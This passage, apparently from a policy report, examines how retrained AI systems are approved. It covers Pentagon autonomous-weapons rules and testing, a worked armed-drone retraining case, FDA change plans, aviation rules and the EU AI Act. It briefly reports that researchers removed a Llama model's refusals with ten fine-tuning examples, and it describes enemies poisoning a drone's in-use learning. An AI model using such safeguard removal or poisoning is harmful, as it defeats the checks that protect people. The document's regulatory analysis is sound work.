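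Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions include weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision, as long as they target objects and not people. A weapon that has already passed needs a new review if any of the following differs so much that it falls outside the earlier approval:

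- its algorithms
- its intended missions
- the environments where it will operate
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures it can expect from an enemy

The directive doesn't specify how much difference is enough to require a new senior review, and it is unclear whether retraining alone changes a weapon's algorithms. It does in the everyday sense of the word, but the Pentagon's manual for testing AI defines an algorithm as the mathematical process that produces a model when run on data. By that definition, retraining a network on new pictures changes the model but not the algorithm. A programme office could then argue that a retrained weapon needs no new review if its missions, targets and surroundings stay the same. The experiments in earlier sections give a good reason to reject this argument, because the same training method produced models with very different refusals when researchers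 changed only the data.

The testing requirement is separate and more strictly worded. After a weapon's initial operational tests, any further change must undergo suitable testing "to ensure that critical safety features have not been degraded", which amounts to a retention test. This requirement applies to semi-autonomous weapons too, regardless of how the military bought them.

The directive also calls for extra tests when a change creates a new operating state, such as searching or attacking, and possibly a full repeat of operational testing when a change affects how the weapon moves between states. These criteria suit systems with fixed rules. Retraining an image classifier can leave all the states unchanged and still cause the weapon to switch from searching to attacking when it detects an ambulance.

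For weapons with AI, testers must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new data. Before fielding, developers must also have shown that they can quickly correct unintended behaviour. The same policy requires new tests after every change, so whoever runs the programme has to find time for both retraining and testing.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the testing rules or the separate duty to carry out a legal review of any modification, so both still apply.

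Few weapons may have gone through the senior review. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it (Breaking Defense, 2023). Either none had met the conditions, or officials had waived the review for those that did. Congress has since sought more information through a provision on notification of waivers, which also adds legal reviews to the existing rules for approving lethal autonomous weapons (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, in AGORA's database of AI laws).

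The directive covers only weapons, so it probably does not apply to a chatbot that recommends targets to a planning officer, although an error there could kill just as many people. CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues in *Defining Autonomy* for treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepts that the directive shows the Pentagon is serious about having a policy, but considers the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical problems of autonomous weapons.

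### The replacement that was due in September 2026

The White House memorandum gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive, and ordered a review every year after that. No new version appears to have been made public by early December. The department might have updated the directive without releasing it, so anyone seeking approval should ask the department which text is in force.

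The memorandum tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and also to test AI systems rigorously and make sure they are reliable, robust and controllable. Gallego questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse how the changes might endanger US forces, and asked what would protect them if the new text shortened testing.

The ban on unapproved changes by vendors could help stop a company from silently making a model worse when retraining it. If OpenAI had sent a military customer the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, the customer would have needed the chance to test it first. But the ban also stops a company from quickly fixing a dangerous model unless the government has someone ready to approve the correction.

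Congress may add its own rules. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a framework that emphasises human judgment and responsibility. The same bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

### Testing under Manual 5000.101

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) explains how to carry out operational tests of systems with AI, meaning tests under realistic conditions of use. It took effect on 9 December 2024. Its rules on data would prevent the leaks between training and testing that make a retention score misleading. They divide the data into four sets:

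| Data set | Purpose | Can the developer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model | Yes |
| Validation | Helps the developer choose settings such as the learning rate | Yes |
| Test | Measures the finished model | Yes, developers and testers share it |
| Independent test | Measures how the model performs in realistic operations | No |

The independent set must share no examples with the other three. It must include situations unlike those in training, and it should grow over time. An operational test agency, separate from the developer, keeps it in reserve.

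Test plans must state when, how and how often the model will be trained, including during testing. For each round of training, the plan must identify the regression testing required, which means repeating earlier tests to check that what used to work still does. Testers must also track versions of the models and data, and allow for the fact that training twice on the same data can produce different models.

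After the system is fielded, testers must help detect data drift promptly, which occurs when inputs gradually stop resembling the training data. They must also support monitoring with measures such as automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. The programme manager must write down in advance what will trigger new tests.

These rules match most of the advice in the earlier sections, but they don't set pass marks. The required measures are accuracy, precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds. Suppose a drone's classifier labels 1,000 vehicles as military trucks, and 990 of them are. Its precision is 99 per cent, whether the other ten are tractors or ambulances. A programme could meet every requirement without limiting how many ambulances the classifier mislabels,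 or how many more it mislabels after retraining.

The manual's largest gap is its scope. It focuses on supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types until test procedures for them mature. It therefore covers an image classifier but not a language model or a drone controller that learned by trial and error. Weapons that use the excluded kinds of AI still come under the directive's general testing rules, but their testers have to work out the details themselves.

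The White House memorandum gave officials 120 days to produce standard methods for testing national security AI, including methods for continuing to check systems after deployment. Officials had to submit the methods for review by 3 October 2026. Publication could come later, and some methods may stay classified.

### Who does the testing

Independent test data is useful only if someone collects it, labels it and keeps it away from the developer. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office wrote the manual, oversees this work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. The military services also have their own test agencies, but the cut leaves fewer people to check those agencies' work.

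In October 2026 GAO, the audit agency that investigated the Patriot failure, published a report on the Pentagon's use of AI. According to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026), officials told the auditors that weapons and other projects with AI do not always closely follow the department's guidelines. *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) says the audit found that the department's AI oversight office is 70 per cent understaffed. That figure comes from a small outlet's summary and is best checked against the audit itself.

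An approver can't assume that someone else has checked a retrained system just because a policy requires it. It is better to ask who ran the independent tests and to see the results.

### When does retraining make a weapon new?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it reviews weapons as a matter of policy, and Directive 3000.09 extends these reviews to modifications.

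The article does not define "new". On a narrow reading, a weapon becomes new only when its function or intended use changes, so routine software updates do not make it new. On a wide reading, any modification that could affect how the weapon uses force requires another review.

| Change | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain a tank detector on more pictures of the same tanks | No new review | New review |
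| Engineers retrain it to find trucks as well | New review | New review |
| A unit takes the unchanged detector from farmland to desert | New review only if this counts as a new use | Possibly none, because nobody modified the weapon |

The last row shows that a weapon can become unlawful to use without any retraining. For example, a detector that rarely confuses ambulances with trucks on green fields may often confuse them on sand.

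The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) leans towards the wide reading. Its 2006 guide to these reviews covers existing weapons whose function changes through modification, and weapons modified after passing a review. In 2021 the ICRC called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those that target people.

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. In 2019 they adopted 11 guiding principles, one of which repeats the duty to review new weapons but does not mention retraining. The United States and Russia have argued that existing law is sufficient. Campaigners count more than 120 states that want a new treaty. States do not share a definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

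Advocates of repeated review argue that lawyers approve a weapon based on evidence of how it behaves, and that retraining makes this evidence out of date. Opponents reply that a force that updates its software every week could never finish its reviews, and would either stop updating or approve updates without properly examining them.

The evidence on forgetting supports repeating the tests every time a weapon is retrained, but not necessarily the whole legal review. A lawyer who relies only on a description of the new training data to decide whether an update is routine could easily be wrong, because it is hard to tell from that description what earlier behaviour the weapon may have lost.

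Lawyers could instead set limits in the first review, such as the highest acceptable rate of attacks on protected vehicles. Testers would check every retrained version against those limits. If a version met them and its role and surroundings were unchanged, the existing legal opinion could cover it. Otherwise, lawyers would review it again. This would keep the legal work manageable, but the opinion could be no more reliable than the test set.

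### Updates within days

An enemy can paint its vehicles, build decoys or change its radio signals much faster than a normal procurement programme can respond. Delays in delivering a correction can be deadly even after engineers have made it. At Dhahran, the corrected Patriot software arrived the day after the Scud struck.

The best-known early case is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses image recognition on drone video. Defense One reported in December 2017 that, a few days into the first trials in the Middle East, the software identified people, cars and buildings correctly about 60 per cent of the time. Just over a week in, after a handful of updates, its accuracy was around 80 per cent.

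That is a large gain in a short time, but the published figures do not show how many negative flips the updates caused. Analysts using Maven's early software were also watching the video themselves and could correct the software's mistakes, whereas an autonomous weapon may act on its own mistake.

The X-62A team could update its learned pilots and fly them again within hours. The aircraft also had a human pilot on board and a safeguard that the updates did not change. Most weapons have no human pilot on board, so the rest of the approval process has to make up for that.

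Much of the testing can also be fast. A computer that checks 50 pictures a second can check 30,000 in ten minutes. Collecting and labelling the pictures takes far longer, and so do live trials. A force that expects to retrain quickly should therefore build its test sets in peacetime, with examples for each constraint, and add recent pictures from the field as they arrive. It can agree in advance which kinds of update a local commander may release once they pass the tests, and which must go back to senior officials.

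### Weapons that learn during use

A weapon would update fastest if it kept adjusting its own weights while operating. A drone could then adapt to a new kind of camouflage in minutes, even without a radio link to its base. There seems to be no public record of a weapon in service that retrains its own target recognition this way, so the arguments rest on how other learning systems behave.

The main objection is that nobody would have tested the version in use. If 100 drones each update themselves 20 times a day, they produce 2,000 new versions a day, and each drone could behave differently from the others. A drone that flew over open desert for a week might see no ambulances and could lose the ability to recognise them.

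An enemy could also influence what the drone learns. For example, parking harmless trucks where they will set off false alarms might teach the drone to ignore real threats. A drone in flight usually has no reliable source of correct answers to learn from, and if it treats its own guesses as correct, it can reinforce a mistake.

Neither US text bans learning during use. Department of Defense testers have to examine how a system behaves as it learns from operational data, and programme managers need a plan to stop that data from damaging the model. But the directive requires suitable tests of any change made after initial testing, and this rule would be very hard to meet if it applied to every adjustment of the weights.

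Freezing the weights before deployment avoids these problems. The drones record what they see, engineers retrain one copy at a base, testers check it, and every drone receives the same approved version. This process delays updates, and in the meantime the frozen model may do badly against whatever the enemy has changed. A force could reduce the effect of the delay by letting the drone adjust a few settings, such as camera exposure, within fixed limits while the weights used to recognise targets stay frozen. Testers can check such settings at both ends of their range, which they can't do for millions of weights.

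### One decision from request to release

Suppose the army has an armed drone that finds and attacks military trucks by itself inside an area a commander has marked on a map. Senior officials approved it for farmland. A unit in the desert wants to use it, but it recognises only 70 per cent of trucks there. The unit asks for a retrained version in two weeks.

The request has to name the constraints first. The commander, a military lawyer and an engineer agree on four:

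| Constraint | Where it is | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Attack nothing outside the marked area | Written rule, using satellite navigation | Keep |
| Do not attack ambulances | Learned | Keep |
| Ask the operator when the recogniser's confidence is below 90 per cent | Written rule that depends on a learned score | Keep |
| Ignore vehicles with canvas covers, which on farmland are mostly trailers | Learned | Remove, because the enemy covers its trucks |

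They also set the pass mark. In both settings, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of ambulances that the drone labels as military trucks must be no higher than 0.3 per cent.

The earlier approval covered only farmland, and the desert is a different operating environment, so the drone needs a new senior review before development and another before fielding. The unit could ask for a waiver on grounds of urgency, but the drone would still need the tests and the legal review. The officials agree to meet quickly, and they approve the development.

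The engineers store the old version and retrain a copy at a low learning rate. They include farmland pictures in the training data, some of them showing ambulances and similar-looking trucks. The test agency then runs the old and new versions on pictures the engineers have never seen, including 3,000 showing ambulances in each setting. The first retrained version fails, so the engineers make a second, which the agency tests on fresh pictures.

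| Test | Old version | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military trucks recognised in the desert | 70% | 91% | 90% |
| Military trucks recognised on farmland | 93% | 93% | 92% |
| Ambulances labelled as military trucks in the desert, out of 3,000 | 41 | 2 | 3 |
| Ambulances labelled as military trucks on farmland, out of 3,000 | 3 | 24 | 2 |

The first candidate was much better at the new task and no worse at finding trucks on farmland, but it mislabelled eight times as many farmland ambulances as the old version. It made 24 errors on the ambulances, 22 of them on pictures the old version had labelled correctly, and it corrected only one of the old version's three errors. McNemar's statistic is 20² ÷ 23, or about 17, so the increase in errors is very unlikely to be due to chance.

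The testers found that most of the 22 pictures showed ambulances with canvas sides. The desert training pictures had included such ambulances, but the farmland ones had not. When the engineers deliberately removed the rule about canvas covers, they accidentally weakened the rule about ambulances.

The engineers added pictures of canvas-sided ambulances on farmland and trained again. The second candidate made three errors in the desert, which gives an upper bound of 7.75 ÷ 3,000, or about 0.26 per cent. It made two errors on farmland, which gives an upper bound of about 0.21 per cent. Both bounds are within the limit.

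The agency also flies the drone past real vehicles 20 times without live weapons. Even if it makes no errors, its true error rate could still be about 14 per cent, so these flights cannot confirm the figures from the pictures. They can show whether the camera produces images like those in the test set when it operates in heat and dust.

At 0.26 per cent, the drone might label two or three of every 1,000 ambulances it met as targets. The lawyer will not accept that near the main road to the field hospital, so the officials approve the drone on condition that an operator confirms every target within five kilometres of the road. They release one numbered version with its weights frozen, for use only in that desert and the original farmland. The unit must record every vehicle the drone detects and report if the share of low-confidence detections doubles.

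Three weeks later it does double, after the enemy starts covering its trucks with sand-coloured netting. The plan for a fault was to return to the stored version, but that version mislabelled 41 of 3,000 desert ambulances, so going back to it would put more patients at risk. The commander instead orders operators to confirm every target until a new version has passed the same tests.

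## Approving retrained systems in medicine, aviation and under EU law

Suppose a company sells triage software to a city hospital. The software reads each emergency patient's nursing notes, pulse, temperature and blood pressure, and flags anyone who should see a doctor within ten minutes. A second hospital wants the software too, but it treats far more elderly patients, so the company retrains the model on that hospital's records.

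Regulators differ on whether a retrained system needs new approval. US medical regulators can approve some kinds of retraining in advance. Aviation authorities treat a retrained model as a changed design. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI, requires a new assessment if an unplanned change affects the system's compliance or if the system's purpose changes.

### A sepsis model trained at four hospitals

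In *Leveraging clinical data across healthcare institutions for continual learning*, Amrollahi, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of retraining in a model that predicted, four hours ahead, which intensive care patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They trained the model on records from four US hospital systems in turn, covering 104,322 patients, and after each stage tested it on patients from all four.

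The researchers set the alarm threshold once, at the level where the model caught 80 per cent of sepsis cases at Hospital A after the first stage. They then compared ordinary retraining with a method that protects earlier learning.

| Measure | Just after training on that hospital | After all four, ordinary retraining | After all four, protected retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A: share of alarms that were correct | 37.28% | 31.28% | 39.27% |
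| Hospital B: area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The area under the curve is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a random case of sepsis than to a random case without it. At Hospital A, ordinary retraining raised the number of false alarms for each correct one from about 1.7 to 2.2. The retrained model also caught fewer of that hospital's sepsis cases.

The protected method combined elastic weight consolidation with replay, and froze the network's first layer. For replay, it stored that layer's outputs instead of patients' records, so hospitals didn't have to share raw records with each other. It also beat ordinary retraining when the researchers changed the order of the hospitals.

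These losses are smaller than many of those seen in language models' refusals. The study also used past records from large academic centres, not a system in live use. But staff at Hospital D, where training finished, would have had no way to notice that the model had become worse at Hospital A.

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, a 2022 review, warns that a model retrained on all past data may fail to adapt when patients or treatments change. It suggests first simulating the updates on past records to see how much old data to include.

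The company could also train a separate model for each hospital. This avoids forgetting, but a new model can still do worse than an existing one on some classes. *Persistent Cross-Institutional Domain Shift in Narrow-Band Imaging Classification of Colorectal Lesions* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained afresh for a second hospital. It recognised more of the lesions in three classes than the first hospital's model did, but fewer in two others, and the paper calls these losses clinically important.

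### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates this kind of software as a medical device. For most devices, a manufacturer must file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining can easily have that effect, so a company that retrained its model every few months might always be waiting for a decision.

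A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get future changes approved together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the final guidance, recommends three parts:

1. A description of the planned modifications. For the triage software, this could be "retrain the model on records from additional emergency departments, using the same inputs".
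2. A modification protocol, which explains how the company will make and test each change. National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) lists its contents as data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
3. An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. The guidance asks the manufacturer to compare the device with each modification against the device without it, and to consider how the modifications affect one another.

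The FDA wants a plan to contain a "limited number" of modifications, each described specifically (FDA Law Blog, *Small Change*, 2025). The changes must also stay within the device's intended use (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Teaching the triage model to recommend drugs would therefore need a new submission. The company would also need one to release a version that fails the plan's acceptance criteria, even if the plan covers the change.

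The plan must also state whether an update is global, meaning every customer gets it, or local. With a local update, the second hospital would get the retrained triage model and the first would keep the old one. This protects the first hospital's patients from any forgetting, but the company must then monitor two versions.

Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised plans for future modifications through all three of its main routes to market. In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps a user take ultrasound pictures of the heart, with such a plan. It published its first draft guidance on these plans three years later.

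### Learned and learning systems in aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls an AI model "learned" if it stays fixed in operation and "learning" if it keeps adapting. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's warning that learning systems may adapt in ways that degrade performance, "ultimately weakening their original safety profile". The guiding principles of the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first released in August 2024, include distinguishing between learned and learning models and using as much existing regulation as possible.

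The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes the same distinction but calls the two kinds offline and online learning. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* covers models that developers train offline and freeze before approval. Neither agency appears to have a standard way to certify an aircraft system that keeps learning in flight.

A frozen model that engineers retrain on the ground is still a learned system, so both agencies can treat the retraining as a change to an approved design. Under long-standing US and EU rules, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and major otherwise. For a major change, US rules require the applicant to show that the change and the areas it affects meet the safety requirements.

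Retraining a neural network could affect everything it does. A camera system retrained to recognise snow-covered runways, for example, might get worse at recognising wet ones.

Europe has not finished its rules for AI in aviation. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that these specifications cover systems that assist people or work with them, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the specifications to each area of aviation.

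Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft. Instead, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, requires the European Commission to take the Act's main requirements into account when writing aviation rules for AI safety components.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The AI Act imposes most of its duties on the providers of high-risk systems, such as software for emergency triage. A provider is, roughly, whoever develops a system and puts it on the market under their own name. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

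Under Article 43(4), a system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if it stays with its current user. A substantial modification is a change after the system goes on sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, quotes this definition.

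Retraining for a second hospital leaves the triage model's purpose unchanged, so the model needs a new assessment only if retraining affects its compliance. The company can find that out only by testing the new version, so it needs to compare the model before and after retraining even to justify skipping the assessment. The Commission was still developing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

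The Act also makes an exception for planned changes, much like the FDA's. If a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, changes that the provider planned, assessed and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications. The definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes planned in the first assessment, which should cover planned retraining by engineers.

However, Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can limit beforehand how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon. A provider can still specify the training method, the tests and the pass marks, and promise to discard any version that fails, as in the FDA's plans. Until the Commission publishes its guidelines, a provider can't be sure that EU authorities will accept this approach.

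Article 15(4) also requires developers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence future inputs. Suppose the triage model wrongly gives low priority to elderly patients with mild chest pain. Doctors then order fewer tests for them and record fewer heart attacks. If the model learns from those records, they will appear to confirm that such patients are at low risk. The company could reduce this risk by thoroughly testing a random sample of low-priority patients and using the results to correct the training data.

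### When the person retraining becomes the provider

If the second hospital retrains the triage model itself and the change counts as a substantial modification, the hospital takes on the provider's duties. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that putting one's own brand on a high-risk system can have the same effect. Giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, for example by fine-tuning a general chatbot to do triage, can also have this effect.

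The July 2026 amendments make this easier for the new provider. The original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing and validation. To measure retention, a hospital needs to run the original model on its own test cases, and it could use this access to do so. The original provider is exempt if it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

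The Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that someone who modifies such a model takes on these duties if the modification reaches a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model that learned from 15 trillion tokens, this would mean retraining all its weights on about five trillion more. Very few organisations will fine-tune a model that heavily, and those that do have to document only their own modification.

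The amount of computation used in retraining does not reliably indicate how much behaviour has changed. Zheng and colleagues removed all of a Llama model's measured refusals with ten training examples, which took far less than a third of the computation used in its original training. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring the change directly, by comparing the original and retrained models' abilities or their answers to individual questions. They leave it to policymakers to decide how much change makes a model new.

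A hospital that stays below the computation threshold can still become the provider of a high-risk system, because that depends on what the system is for.

### Later deadlines for high-risk systems

The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the Act lists, including emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
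| Safety components and products under existing EU product laws, including many medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Triage software can belong to both groups. Under the amendments, its provider should then follow the assessment procedure for medical devices, but preparing for the earlier date would be safest.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The original Act treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. The company could therefore lose the exemption if it retrains its triage model for the second hospital in 2028. It keeps the exemption if it installs the old version there unchanged, even though that version is worse at recognising urgent cases among the hospital's elderly patients. Medical device law still applies, but the exemption gives the company a reason not to retrain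 the model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### The triage model at the second hospital

Suppose the company retrains the model and then tests the old and new versions on patients whose records it did not use in training. Children under five make up a tenth of the first hospital's urgent patients.

| Urgent patients that the model flags | Old version | Retrained version |
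|---|---|---|
| Second hospital, all ages | 85% | 94% |
| First hospital, all ages | 95% | 93% |
| First hospital, children under five | 96% | 81% |

The second hospital sees few small children, so retraining on its records did little to preserve the model's earlier performance on them. The new version passes if the company's plan allows a drop of up to three points in the overall figure at the first hospital, but fails if the plan sets a limit for each age group.

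A local update would not affect children at the first hospital, but the few at the second would still depend on the weakened model. The company therefore has to test the old and new versions on small children there as well, probably with extra cases from elsewhere.

The table compares the company's duties. Aviation law does not cover hospital software, so that row shows what an equivalent approach would involve.

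| Rules | What to document | What to retest | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, with a plan that covers new hospitals | The retraining, the test results and any changes to the labelling | Everything in the protocol, against criteria that the FDA has already reviewed | No new submission if the version meets every criterion |
| Aviation approach | The new version and every function that the retraining could affect | All of those functions, which may mean everything the model does | The change itself, for approval before use if it is major |
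| AI Act, retraining planned in the first assessment | The planned change and its limits, in the original technical documentation | Whether the new version stays within those limits and still meets the requirements | Serious incidents, mostly under the rules for medical devices |
| AI Act, retraining not planned | The change and the evidence of its effect on compliance | Whether compliance has changed and, if so, the full conformity assessment | The same incidents, plus a new declaration of conformity after a new assessment |

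If the triage software uses a language model to read nurses' notes, the company should also check that the model still follows instructions after retraining. *A Language Model for Pediatric Occupational Therapy Documentation* (2026) reports that language models began to ignore instructions after further training on clinical notes that contained no instructions.

### Which rules require evidence of retention

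The FDA's approach comes closest to requiring evidence that a system has kept its old behaviour, because the manufacturer has to compare the modified device with the unmodified one. But the guidance only makes recommendations, and the comparison can detect only losses that the plan's tests measure. If the plan did not report results for small children separately, the comparison would not reveal the loss in the example.

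Aviation rules protect a system's old functions if the applicant and the authority recognise that a change could affect them. When a neural network is retrained, both should assume that the retraining could affect every old function unless tests show otherwise.

The AI Act requires the new version to meet the Act's standards, but not to match the old version. A triage model could become less accurate for children and still comply if its remaining accuracy is appropriate for its purpose. The US military directive is more explicit than any of these civilian rules, since it requires tests for the loss of critical safety features after a change. A company can make up for the less explicit civilian rules by including the full before-and-after procedure in its FDA plan or EU technical documentation, with a separate pass mark for each patient group and each constraint.
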